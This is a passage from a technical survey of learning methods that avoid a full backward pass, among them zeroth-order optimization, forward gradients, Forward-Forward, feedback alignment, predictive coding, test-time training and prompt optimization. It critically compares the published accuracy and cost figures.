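Chaubard and Kochenderfer (2025) had already trained much larger LSTMs, with 100,000 to 1.1 billion weights, in *Scaling Recurrent Neural Networks to a Billion Parameters with Zero-Order Optimization*. The networks apparently started from random weights. They learned to predict the next character in the Penn Treebank, a small collection of mostly newspaper text, from sequences of only ten characters, or about two words. Even a perfect model would learn little about grammar or meaning from sequences that short.

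The table gives the validation loss in nats per character. The zeroth-order runs used 512 directions, or 1,024 forward passes, per update.

| Weights | Backpropagation | Loss values |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.42 | 2.37 |
| 1 million | 2.40 | 2.50 |
| 10 million | 2.84 | 2.50 |
| 100 million | Did not fit on the GPU | 2.47 |

Chaubard and Kochenderfer conclude that their method matches or beats backpropagation, but backpropagation did better at 1 million weights. Its poor result at 10 million was due to overfitting, which is easy on such a small dataset. Without backpropagation, the network with 100 million weights did worse than the one with 100,000. Chaubard and Kochenderfer also plot a training curve for the network with 1.1 billion weights and report that larger networks reached lower losses, but the table doesn't show this trend. The experiment shows that the method can run stably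 at a billion weights, but it provides very little evidence about what a network of that size can learn this way.

The largest network tested had 4.3 billion weights, but it only had to memorize one fixed random sequence. In the same test, a network with 300,000 weights needed up to 19 times fewer updates than with backpropagation. But each update took 1,024 forward passes, while a backpropagation step takes the equivalent of three, so training still took about 18 times as much arithmetic in total.

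The paper's speed comparisons are also hard to interpret. One update of the 1.1-billion-weight network took 777 seconds on one GPU and 19.3 seconds on eight. That is a 40-fold speedup from eight times the hardware, so something else must have changed between the two measurements.

Chaubard and Kochenderfer set the learning rate equal to the perturbation size ε. They suspect that many earlier attempts were unstable because those attempts used a learning rate about 1,000 times larger than ε, so a step could go far beyond the region where the program had measured the loss.

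According to Chaubard and colleagues, Allaire, Ghazvini Nejad and colleagues also studied the difficulty of zeroth-order pretraining in 2025, using a model with 20 million weights. In 2026, Allaire and other colleagues introduced KronZO and used it to pretrain GPT-2 Small, which has about 124 million weights. KronZO builds its perturbations from Kronecker products, which multiply every entry of one small matrix by the whole of another. A 32 by 32 matrix and a 24 by 24 matrix give a 768 by 768 perturbation from 1,600 random numbers instead of about 590,000. This saves memory but doesn't by itself reduce the number of directions that pretraining has to explore.

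### Which model is the largest?

These models' losses aren't comparable because the models used different text, and some text is harder to predict. EGGROLL's model scored 3.40 bits per byte, or 2.36 nats per byte, on MiniPile, while SOMA scored 1.76 on educational web pages. The same two-expert SOMA model that scored 1.76 on its own test set scored 2.07 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. That difference is larger than the two-expert model's lead over the undivided model.

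The unit of loss also affects the comparison. A GPT-2 token is roughly four bytes of English text, so the stalled run's 8.5 nats per token is about 2.1 nats per byte. That is close to the loss of SOMA's undivided models, even though the stalled model had probably learned little beyond which tokens are common. It had the advantage of a large vocabulary that already contains whole words, which a byte-level model has to learn to spell.

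The largest model with good evidence of useful pretraining is therefore SOMA, with about 8.4 million weights. Its loss kept falling over millions of updates, and the two-expert version also did better than the undivided models on text from a different source. "Useful" is generous, since the same architecture learns far more with backpropagation. KronZO's GPT-2 Small is about 15 times as large and might qualify, but Chaubard and colleagues report no loss for it. The 1.1-billion-weight LSTM is even larger, but its ten characters of context are too few for a meaningful test of a language model.

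### Forward passes that help backpropagation

After their 355-million-weight run stalled, Ma and colleagues turned to ZO-Curv, a method in which one machine trains the model by backpropagation while idle inference servers, using only forward passes, estimate the curvature of the loss for each weight. The trainer takes smaller steps for weights with high curvature and larger steps for the rest. A rough estimate can be enough, because an error in the curvature changes the size of a step but not its direction. The trainer also limits how far any weight can move in one step.

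By contrast, mixing zeroth-order gradient estimates into the exact gradient gave worse results than AdamW alone.

A model with 770 million weights reached AdamW's final loss in 3.9 hours instead of 7.5. After the same 20,000 steps, its loss was 2.70, compared with 2.84 for AdamW. The servers did 1,024 forward passes per step, so the method saves time only if those machines would otherwise be idle. Ma and colleagues simulated the servers on the same eight GPUs that did the training, so the method has yet to be tested on a real pool of idle machines.

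Curvature may not be the reason for the speedup. In Ma and colleagues' formula, the average estimate for each weight is roughly its true curvature plus a constant, which is the sum of all the curvatures divided by the number of directions. With 770 million weights and 512 directions, that constant is about 1.5 million times the average curvature. Unless a few weights have enormous curvature, the estimates are almost the same for every weight. Much of the gain could come from the limit on step sizes instead. A run with one constant for all the weights would show how much the curvature estimates contribute.

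ZO-Curv also lacks one of the main advantages of zeroth-order training, that machines can exchange single numbers. At every step, the trainer sends out the new weights and gets back a list with one number per weight. If each number took two bytes and training ran at the speed of the AdamW run, this would require about 9 gigabits per second in each direction. ZO-Curv therefore suits idle servers in the same data center as the trainer, not scattered machines on slow connections.

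## Do learning rules without a backward pass scale?

Learning rules without a backward pass scale only in part. The standard test is ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The most accurate of these rules comes within 1.5 percentage points of backpropagation, but it also passes errors back through the layers, though in a different way. Rules that update every layer locally are at least 20 points less accurate than backpropagation. There is little evidence on language models, and the best of it comes from methods that still use backpropagation inside blocks of several layers.

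In backpropagation, a layer can't update until every later layer has finished. According to *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026), local rules could reduce traffic between layers, update layers in parallel and perhaps save energy, given suitable hardware. Many researchers in this area also want a rule that a brain could plausibly use, so accuracy isn't always their main goal.

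### Forward gradients

A forward pass can compute a forward gradient by tracking how fast each value changes as the weights move in one random direction. In the two-weight example, x = 2, w₁ = 3, w₂ = 0.5 and the right answer is 5. If the direction is (1, 1), both weights rise at a rate of 1. Then h = 6 rises at a rate of 2, and y = 3 rises at 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 6 = 7. The loss changes at 2 × (3 − 5) × 7 = −28, and multiplying the direction by this slope gives the forward gradient, (−28, −28).

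This estimate, like the one from two losses, is right on average but gets noisier as the number of weights grows. It removes only the small error that comes from taking a finite step.

*Gradients without Backpropagation* reports that forward gradients matched backpropagation's best loss in about a fifth to three fifths of the time on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Both methods used plain gradient descent with the same learning rate, which was never above 0.0002. That is very low for such a small problem, so backpropagation probably performed far below its best.

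*Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses* (Ren, Kornblith and colleagues, 2022) reduced the noise in two ways. The first was to perturb each layer's outputs instead of its weights. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so this cuts the random direction from a million entries to 1,000. The program then multiplies the estimated slope for each output by the layer's inputs to get the weight gradient, and this step adds no further noise.

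The two-by-two layer from the section on inference chips had true output slopes of (1, −1). A random-sign direction for its two outputs gives an estimate of either (0, 0) or (2, −2), which average to the true slopes. The relative variance is 1, compared with 3 for perturbing its four weights. Each example in a batch can also have its own perturbation without its own copy of the weights, so a larger batch reduces the noise further. However, the program has to keep the activations until it knows the loss.

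Ren and colleagues then split the network into blocks of layers, each image into patches and the activations into groups, and gave each combination its own local loss. One of their larger networks had about a quarter of a million losses. Each loss depends on only a few perturbed numbers, which reduces noise for the same reason that SOMA's independent experts do. The last layer still used its exact gradient.

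The table gives accuracy on test images. The ImageNet network had 17.3 million weights.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, one loss | 97.6% | 66.4% | 63.2% |
| Backpropagation inside blocks, local losses | 97.2% | 66.2% | 45.6% |
| Perturbed weights, one loss | 91.4% | 44.1% | 2.3% |
| Perturbed outputs, one loss | 96.2% | 40.3% | 1.2% |
| Perturbed weights, local losses | 94.3% | 47.3% | 2.6% |
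| Perturbed outputs, local losses | 97.5% | 69.3% | 41.6% |

On ImageNet, neither change helped much alone, but together they raised accuracy from 2.3% to 41.6%, which is 21.6 points below ordinary backpropagation. The local losses, rather than noise, account for 17.6 of those points, since training with them reached only 45.6% even with exact gradients.

The apparent win on CIFAR-10 probably comes from noise limiting overfitting, which backpropagation can also limit in other ways. Ren and colleagues trained without altering the images to add variety, and backpropagation reached 0% error on the training set, while their method got 19% of it wrong. *How to guess a gradient* (2023) also found that, in this kind of network, backpropagation fits the training images better but noisy estimates do better on new ones.

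Progress since then has been modest. *Towards Scalable Backpropagation-Free Gradient Estimation* (Wang, Markou and Campbell, 2025) reports that forward gradients still work poorly beyond small networks, and that earlier attempts to reduce the noise made the estimates wrong on average.

### Forward-Forward

Geoffrey Hinton, a co-author of the 1986 paper that made backpropagation popular, proposed the Forward-Forward algorithm in 2022. It replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass on deliberately wrong data. For image classification, an update has four steps:

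1. The program pairs an image with its correct label to make a positive example, and with a wrong label to make a negative one.
2. It runs both through the first layer and computes a score called goodness for each. In the original version, this is the sum of the squared activations.
3. It compares each goodness with a threshold. The layer's loss is high if the positive example scores below the threshold or the negative one scores above it.
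4. It changes that layer's weights to reduce the loss. The layer's activations become the input of the next layer, which has a loss of its own.

Suppose a positive example gives the activations 1 and 2, so its goodness is 1² + 2² = 5, and the threshold is 4. The logistic function turns the difference of 1 into a probability of 0.73 that the example is positive. The slope of the loss with respect to the goodness is 0.73 − 1 = −0.27, so the slopes with respect to the two activations are −0.27 × 2 × 1 = −0.54 and −0.27 × 2 × 2 = −1.08. Multiplying these by the layer's inputs gives the weight gradient.

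Forward-Forward therefore uses derivatives, but only within one layer, and it never multiplies by the transposed weights. It takes more arithmetic than backpropagation. With N weights, the two forward passes take about 4N operations and the two sets of weight gradients another 4N, for a total of about 8N, compared with 6N for backpropagation. The standard version also needs several forward passes to classify a new image, because the program tries the image with each possible label. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2025) reports that results can depend heavily on the learning rate and the threshold.

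In *NoProp*, Li, Teh and Pascanu (2025) list the original algorithm's accuracy on MNIST as 98.63%, compared with 99.46% for a different network they trained by backpropagation. MNIST is easy, and the algorithm did much worse on harder tests. When Shing, Koyama and Akiba (2025) used it to train a 12-layer vision transformer in *DiffusionBlocks*, the model reached 7.85% on CIFAR-100, compared with 60.25% for backpropagation.

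The best ImageNet result comes from *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (2025), which adapts the method to convolutional networks and reports 51.58% accuracy. A survey, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), gives 26.21% for the same method, possibly from an earlier version. The survey also cites 76.21% for ResNet-50, a standard network trained by backpropagation. That is about 25 points above the best result, but the networks differ, so the gap is only a rough guide to the effect of the training method.

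### Training blocks separately

NoProp divides a network into ten blocks and trains each one separately. A block receives an image and a noisy copy of its correct label, and learns to predict the clean label. The first blocks get mostly noise, and the last ones get a nearly clean copy. The training program creates the noisy labels, so no block needs another's output during training. To classify a new image, the network starts with pure noise in place of the label, and each block removes some of it.

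The best versions of NoProp reached 99.54% accuracy on MNIST, 80.54% on CIFAR-10 and 46.06% on CIFAR-100. Backpropagation through similar blocks reached at most 99.46%, 79.92% and 47.80%. On CIFAR-10, NoProp also reduced GPU memory from 1.17 to 0.64 GB. But these backpropagation baselines are low. *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.2% on CIFAR-10 and 68.0% on CIFAR-100 for a 32-layer network trained with backpropagation.

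NoProp also still uses backpropagation within each block, which is a small network with several layers. The paper's original title described training without back-propagation, but a revised version says "without Full Back-propagation". Ren and colleagues note that most local learning methods of the preceding decade also used backpropagation within each module.

Shing and colleagues apply the same idea to transformers. Their 12-layer vision transformer, split into three blocks of four layers, reached 59.30% on CIFAR-100, less than a point below ordinary training. Splitting a 24-layer ImageNet image generator into three blocks improved its FID, a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, from 12.09 to 10.63. Only one block needs gradients at a time, so activation memory falls roughly in proportion to the number of blocks.

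Shing and colleagues also trained 12-layer language models in four blocks of three layers. They compared the models' writing with real text using MAUVE, a similarity score where higher is better. On news sentences, the split model scored 0.71 and the ordinary model 0.50. On web text, the split model scored 0.82 and the ordinary model 0.85. MAUVE doesn't measure how well a model predicts real text, which is the usual test of pretraining. Shing and colleagues say that measure is hard to compute for their method.

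A better measurement comes from a 12-layer language model that fills in hidden characters instead of predicting the next token. Splitting it into three blocks improved its score on Wikipedia text from 1.56 to 1.45 bits per character. This is good evidence that blocks of a small language model can train separately. But gradients still pass through several layers at a time, and nobody has shown that the method works for a model with billions of weights.

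### Random feedback

Feedback alignment keeps the layer-by-layer backward pass but replaces the transposed weights with fixed random numbers. In the two-weight example, backpropagation multiplies the output's slope of −4 by w₂ = 0.5 to get the slope for h. Feedback alignment uses a random number b in place of w₂. If b is 1, the first layer receives −4 instead of −2, and w₁ still moves in the right direction. If b is −1, w₁ moves in the wrong direction at first. The method can still work because training tends to align the forward weights with the feedback weights.

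Direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to every layer, each through its own random matrix, so no layer has to wait for the one above. In 2020, *Direct Feedback Alignment Scales to Modern Deep Learning Tasks and Architectures* used it to train a transformer language model on a dataset of more than 100 million tokens. On ImageNet, however, direct feedback alignment reached only 8.8% accuracy in Ren and colleagues' network, compared with 63.2% for backpropagation.

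Lin and colleagues argue that a fixed matrix can't replace all the later layers, because their effect depends on the input. For each part of the network, they train a small extra network to predict the label from that part's activations. The derivative of this small network converts the output error into a training signal.

On ImageNet, this raised the accuracy of ResNet-32 from 44.20% with plain direct feedback alignment to 61.28%, compared with 69.22% for backpropagation. The accuracy of a small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, rose from 0.72% to 66.27%, compared with 73.58% for backpropagation. In both cases, Lin and colleagues divided the network into only three modules and used backpropagation inside each. They estimate that computing the gradients for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 could take less than a quarter of the time backpropagation takes, if all the modules run in parallel.

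### Letting the network settle

In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activations of the next. Those activations can differ from the prediction, but the penalty is half the squared difference. After an ordinary forward pass, every difference is zero. The program then nudges the output slightly towards the right answer and lets all the activations adjust until the total penalty stops falling.

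In the two-weight example, a nudge of strength 0.01 makes y settle about 0.04 above its prediction and h about 0.02 above its own. Multiplying each difference by its layer's input (6 for w₂, 2 for w₁) and dividing by 0.01 gives 24 and 4, the sizes of the true slopes for w₂ and w₁. Both shifts are upward, so both weights should rise. Each layer needs only its own difference and input to compute its update.

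Equilibrium propagation is a more general method that compares a system's settled states with and without a nudge, and it also applies to physical systems such as networks of resistors. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) combined it with predictive coding in a ten-layer convolutional network. The network reached 66.2% accuracy on full-size ImageNet photographs, compared with 67.7% for backpropagation. Earlier work on either method had used smaller images or smaller datasets.

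This is the closest match to backpropagation on ImageNet, which is unsurprising because the method approximates the same gradient. In the example, h moves by 0.02 because 0.04 passes back through w₂ = 0.5. With full layers, this step multiplies by the transposed weights, as a backward pass does. Kerjan and colleagues found that settling works best with about as many steps as the network has layers, enough for the nudge to travel from the output to the input.

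This makes training slower on an ordinary chip. Their most accurate version settles twice, once nudged towards the answer and once away from it. If it takes ten steps each time, and each step needs a forward and a transposed matrix product for every layer, training would take at least 13 times as much arithmetic as backpropagation. A physical system could settle by itself, but Kerjan and colleagues say it is unclear whether efficient hardware could do this for predictive coding. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) says nobody knows whether the method can train standard transformers.

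### Why local training loses accuracy with depth

Backpropagation adjusts the first layer to improve the final output, while a local loss trains each layer only to improve its own prediction. A curved edge in a photograph, for example, may be little help in identifying the category until a later layer combines it with other edges. If an early layer has to predict the category itself, it may discard the edge, and later layers can't recover it. *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (2026) calls this loss of information a major limitation of local learning.

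Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, identify two further problems with Forward-Forward. All the layers change at once, so each one trains on inputs that keep shifting. By their analysis, the loss can fall quickly and then level off above its minimum. The activations for different images can also become more alike with each layer, which makes it harder for later layers to tell the images apart. Their convergence proof applies only near the starting weights, and it gives an upper limit on the error without showing that training must get stuck. One of their experiments did show a fast fall followed by a plateau.

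Results from other methods fit this explanation. When Lin and colleagues split ResNet-32 into 16 modules instead of four, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 55.4% to 50.5%. Backpropagation reached 68.0%. Shing and colleagues' image generator had a better FID with two blocks than with none (9.90 against 12.09), but a worse one with six (14.43). Even with six blocks, each block had four layers, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if every layer were trained alone.

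*Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* argues that wider layers can close the gap between layer-wise training and backpropagation when a network learns from unlabeled images, presumably because wider layers can keep more information. But doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights, and the added computation could easily exceed what omitting the backward pass saves. The paper also cites earlier work in which local training nearly matched backpropagation in 11-layer networks. That work gave each layer a multi-layer classifier, which restores some of the depth that local training removes.

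Li and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every block the original image, so no block depends on what an earlier one kept. They suggest that deep networks may not need to build each layer's features on those of the layer below. Their small image tests aren't enough to show whether this is true, and it seems less likely to hold for language models, which have to combine information across a long text.

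### Which rules could run on an inference chip?

A chip that returns only final outputs can't run any of these rules unchanged, because they all need activations or derivatives from inside the network. A fully programmable chip could run all of them, but it could also run backpropagation, usually with better results. The rules are most useful on hardware that can return activations and accept new weights but can multiply by those weights only in the forward direction.

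| Rule | Best result | Backpropagation | Needed besides forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward gradients with local losses (Ren and colleagues) | 41.6% on ImageNet | 63.2% | Perturbed activations and their derivatives |
| Forward-Forward (*Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding*) | 51.6% on ImageNet | 76.2%, different network | Weight gradients within each layer |
| Separate blocks (Shing and colleagues) | 59.3% on CIFAR-100 | 60.3% | Backpropagation through four layers |
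| Direct feedback alignment with small extra networks (Lin and colleagues) | 66.3% on ImageNet | 73.6% | Backpropagation within three modules |
| Equilibrium propagation (Kerjan and colleagues) | 66.2% on ImageNet | 67.7% | Repeated products with transposed weights |

Forward-Forward fits such a chip best. The chip could run both forward passes as ordinary inference while another processor computes the weight gradients from the activations, as the CPU did in two of the Apple Neural Engine projects. Plain direct feedback alignment could also work if each layer trains separately, since multiplying the output error by a fixed matrix is the same operation as running a layer. Ren and colleagues' method could replace its exact derivatives with the difference between two forward passes, one with small changes added to the activations.

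## Can a model learn while it is being used?

Yes, and most methods need no backward pass through the model during use. They change an adapter, small matrices inside the model, or only the prompt. The gains can be large on suitable tasks. But all of these methods start from a model already trained with backpropagation, and much of what the model learns during use is lost when the text or problem ends.

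Researchers use "test-time training" and similar names for several different things:

| Method | What changes | How long the change lasts | Backward pass during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps on the current problem | Usually an adapter | Usually until the problem is finished | Yes, through the model |
| Fast-weight layers | A small matrix or network inside a layer | Until the text ends | None, or a short one inside the layer |
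| Forward-only search | Added inputs or a few normalization weights | While similar inputs keep arriving | No |
| Adapter-writing networks | An adapter | As long as someone keeps it | No |
| Learning from sampled attempts | The prompt | As long as someone keeps it | No |

### Gradient steps on the current problem

The most literal form of test-time training is fine-tuning the model when it is given a problem to solve. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) tested this on ARC's colored-grid puzzles. If a puzzle has four example pairs of grids, the program puts three in the prompt and trains the model to produce the fourth. It repeats this for each pair and also flips, rotates and recolors the grids, which gives up to 250 training examples. The program trains a low-rank adapter on these examples and uses it only for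 that puzzle.

On 80 puzzles, this raised the accuracy of a Llama model with 1 billion weights from 5% to 29%. A model with 8 billion weights reached 53.0% on the full public validation set. Both models had already been fine-tuned on synthetic puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on that year's ARC competition, describes test-time training as a dominant approach among the entries based on language models.

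*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning on one hard problem at a time. Its method, TTT-Discover, started from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In each of 50 steps, the model wrote 512 candidate solutions, often building on good earlier ones. A program scored them, and the trainer updated an adapter by backpropagation. The update gave extra weight to the best attempts because a single excellent solution is enough here, whereas ordinary GRPO is designed to raise the average score.

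The table compares the results with the best of 25,600 attempts by the same model with frozen weights. The first two problems are to find the tightest bound on a mathematical constant, and the last is to write a fast GPU program.

| Problem | Best human result | Frozen model | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
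| Matrix program on an H100, microseconds | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |

TTT-Discover didn't always set a record. It fell short of an earlier AI result on a second autocorrelation inequality, and its programs for another GPU task were no faster than the best human entry.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of changing the weights, because the frozen model made every attempt from scratch while TTT-Discover could improve on its earlier solutions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested OpenEvolve, a search program that reuses earlier solutions without changing the weights. It did worse than TTT-Discover on both mathematical problems in the table, but its prompts grew so long that many attempts ran out of space. SimpleTES, which *CURIO* (2026) describes as a frozen-model search with reusable histories, might be a fairer baseline.

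A TTT-Discover run cost about $500. About a third of the arithmetic was inference, and the rest went into training the adapter. Because that training uses backpropagation at test time, a chip that can't run a backward pass can't run TTT-Discover on its own.

### A model built to train as it reads

A language model can also take gradient steps on the text it is reading. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) does this with a transformer that can attend directly to only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the model computes its prediction loss on them and runs a backward pass through the last quarter of its blocks. It then updates some of the weights in those blocks, which can retain information about older text. By the usual count, a backward pass through a quarter of the model adds roughly half the arithmetic of a forward pass.

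The model needs special preparation to learn this way. Ordinary pretraining optimizes how well the weights work as they are, but Tandon and colleagues optimized how well they work after the updates. They ran the updates during pretraining and backpropagated through them, which requires gradients of gradients. In a small test with a transformer that had no attention, updating an ordinarily trained model helped only slightly, while the specially trained version did almost as well as a model with full attention.

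With 3 billion weights and a context of 128,000 tokens, the model predicted text better than a transformer with full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast. But it recalled details poorly. It retrieved a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. The updates seem to store information that helps predict the text in general, and an arbitrary passkey doesn't help with that.

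### Weights that change inside the forward pass

Fast-weight layers avoid a long backward pass by giving each layer its own small learning problem. Each layer has a matrix W that changes with every token, called its fast weights. The model's ordinary weights, called slow weights in this context, turn each token into a key k, a value v and a learning rate η. The layer then tries to make W return the value when it receives the key:

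W ← W − η(Wk − v)kᵀ

This is called the delta rule. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) derives it as one gradient step on the squared error between Wk and v.

Suppose W starts at zero and η = 1. The first token has the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 1). The error Wk − v is (−2, −1), so the update gives W the rows (2, 0) and (1, 0). Multiplying W by the key now gives the token's value, (2, 1).

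The second token has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (0, 1). W currently returns (1.2, 0.6) for this key, so the error is (1.2, −0.4). After the update, W has the rows (1.28, −0.96) and (1.24, 0.32), and it returns exactly (0, 1) for the second key. But it now returns (1.28, 1.24) for the first key instead of (2, 1), because the two keys are not at right angles. If they were, storing the second value would not have changed the first, but a matrix with two columns has room for only two such keys.

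The update has the same form as the weight gradient Δxᵀ from the section on inference chips, with the error as Δ and the key as x. It never multiplies by the transposed weights because it doesn't need to pass an error to a layer below. A chip that runs a delta-rule model therefore already takes gradient steps during ordinary inference.

DeltaNet is the basic model of this kind. Tandon and colleagues note that a later version was tested at scale in Kimi Linear, a large language model. *Titans* (2025) replaces the matrix with a small network of several layers and adds momentum and weight decay, two standard features of optimizers. Updating this network takes a short backward pass, though from outside the model appears to run only a forward pass. In-Place TTT instead makes similar updates to layers that a transformer already has, according to *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026).

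The slow weights determine what the fast weights store and how strongly. According to *Neural Differential Equations for Learning to Program Neural Nets* (2022), the slow weights typically learn by gradient descent, so training a model with these layers still involves backpropagation. The fast weights also don't build up skills from one text to the next. *ATLAS* (2025) prefers the term "test time memorization" because usually nothing carries over once the memory is cleared.

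Even "memorization" may be too strong a word for what some of these models do. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) retrained several of them with the sign of the update reversed, so that every step made the stored values less accurate. A language model's perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave it equally uncertain, improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19. An image classifier's accuracy rose from 79.3% to 79.6%. If the layers worked by storing values accurately, reversing the update should have made the models much worse. A likely explanation is that the slow weights learned to produce values with the opposite sign.

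Liu and colleagues prove that many such layers are a form of linear attention, a simpler mechanism that adds up products of values and keys. Reducing their language model to standard linear attention raised its perplexity by 0.87 points, or about 5%, which they call marginal. That increase is 0.05 nats per token, more than twice the improvement Tandon and colleagues' updates made over the same kind of transformer without them in a test on 8,000-token texts. The reversed-sign experiment may also not apply to the delta rule. With the settings in the example above, reversing the update would double the error each time, and changing the sign of the values couldn't undo that.

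### Adapting with forward passes alone

Image classifiers often lose accuracy when photographs are blurred or noisy, and while in use they have no correct labels to learn from. Forward-only adaptation searches for a small change that makes the model behave more as it does on ordinary images. *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes* (2024) describes FOA, which leaves the weights frozen and adds a few trainable vectors to the input. FOA tries several versions of these vectors on each batch and scores them without labels. For ImageNet, the scoring needs only about 32 ordinary images as a reference.

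The search uses CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns which combinations of changes work well together. It keeps a table with an entry for every pair of numbers in the search, which comes to about 5.3 million entries for three input vectors of 768 numbers each. *FOZO* (2026) attributes slow learning to the size of this table and instead compares two opposite perturbations per batch, as MeZO does. *Subspace Optimization for Backpropagation-Free Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) keeps CMA-ES but restricts it to a small subspace, because the useful changes lie in few directions.

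All three methods adjust at most a few thousand numbers, so they avoid most of the noise that makes zeroth-order training difficult for large models. The classifier can also already recognize the categories and only has to adapt to unfamiliar image quality, so the methods' success is only weak evidence that a model could learn new skills this way.

### Networks that write an adapter

A second network can learn to produce adapters directly. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) trained such a network, called a hypernetwork, for the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2. The frozen model reads a document, and the hypernetwork turns the resulting activations into a low-rank adapter. The model can then answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt.

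Training the hypernetwork requires backpropagation. For each training document, the program compares the model's answers when the document is in its prompt with its answers when it has only the adapter, and updates the hypernetwork to reduce the difference. After training, writing an adapter for a new document takes a forward pass through each network.

On SQuAD, the adapters reached 82.5% of the score the model gets when it can read the passage, and each took less than a second to write. In a test on 100 examples, they reached 86.6%. Training a separate adapter for each passage by gradient descent on 100 generated questions reached 65.0% and took more than ten minutes per passage. Gradient descent on the actual test question reached 98.8%, but a real system wouldn't know the question in advance.

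An earlier method, Text-to-LoRA, also writes adapters in one pass, but it stored passages poorly in the same experiments because it had learned from a narrower kind of data. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) generates the adapter for all layers together rather than separately for each layer. *vSFT* (2026) repeats the process as an agent works, turning a supervisor's written feedback into new weight changes.

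*Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) scaled the idea up to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. Most of the hypernetwork's training used models with 1 to 3 billion weights, and the final stage took about three days on 64 H200 GPUs. On documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the large model predicted the next token correctly 84.9% of the time with the adapter and 63.4% without it.

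This is good evidence that the adapters contain much of the text, but Devine and colleagues didn't test whether the model could use the text to answer questions or reason. Reproducing a document is also easier when the model is always given the correct previous words.

### Learning from attempts without changing the weights

Besides putting worked examples in a prompt, a program can improve the prompt's instructions by trial and error. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, do this in four steps:

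1. The program runs the current prompt on a few tasks and records the model's reasoning, any error messages and the scores.
2. A language model reads the records, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
3. The program tests the new prompt on the same tasks and discards it if the score hasn't improved.
4. It scores each surviving prompt on a separate set of tasks. It then picks the next one to revise from those that did best on at least one task.

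Keeping several prompts prevents the search from getting stuck on one that is good on average but hard to improve. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B, and each GRPO run used 24,000 rollouts.

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several articles | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench, following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
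| HoVer, finding evidence for claims | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA, protecting private information | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025, contest mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA gained 9.6 points on average, and GRPO gained 3.7. GRPO trained an adapter, so each of its tokens took about three times as much arithmetic as GEPA's. If the rollouts were equally long, GRPO used about 18 times as much arithmetic in total, not counting the calls that rewrote GEPA's prompts.

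GEPA's largest gains may partly reflect poor starting prompts. For one step of the HotpotQA system, the original prompt only named the inputs and the output. GEPA's version for another model included an instruction to search for information missing from the first set of articles. A person could have written that instruction, while GRPO had to learn the same behavior from scores. On AIME, where a better description of the task helps less, GRPO gained more than twice as much as GEPA.

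GEPA can also learn more from each rollout than whether it passed or failed, because an error message can identify the mistake. GRPO could run for longer, and Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects use hundreds of thousands of rollouts, so their comparison is better evidence that GEPA learns quickly than that it can ultimately perform better.

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to GRPO. After a group of attempts is scored, the model explains why some succeeded and others failed. It turns the explanations into short pieces of advice, which it can add to, edit or delete after each batch. The advice goes into the prompt for later problems.

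The experiment used 100 math problems, with five attempts per problem in each of three rounds, or 1,500 rollouts in all. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which had a tool for running code, improved from 80.0% to 82.7% on AIME 2024 and from 67.9% to 73.3% on AIME 2025. The learning process cost about $18. Advice that the model wrote without attempting any problems didn't help, so the gain came from the attempts and not just from a longer prompt.

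Cai and colleagues compare this with about $10,000 for ReTool, which used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen 2.5 model with 32 billion weights, and point out that their system scored higher. But DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus was already better than the trained Qwen model before it learned anything. Comparing models that started at about the same level gives a different picture:

| Method and model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Approximate cost |
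|---|---|---|---|
| Weight training (ReTool), Qwen2.5-32B | 29.6% → 67.0% | 23.1% → 49.3% | $10,000 |
| Advice in the prompt, Qwen3-32B | 29.1% → 33.5% | 19.5% → 25.4% | $4 |

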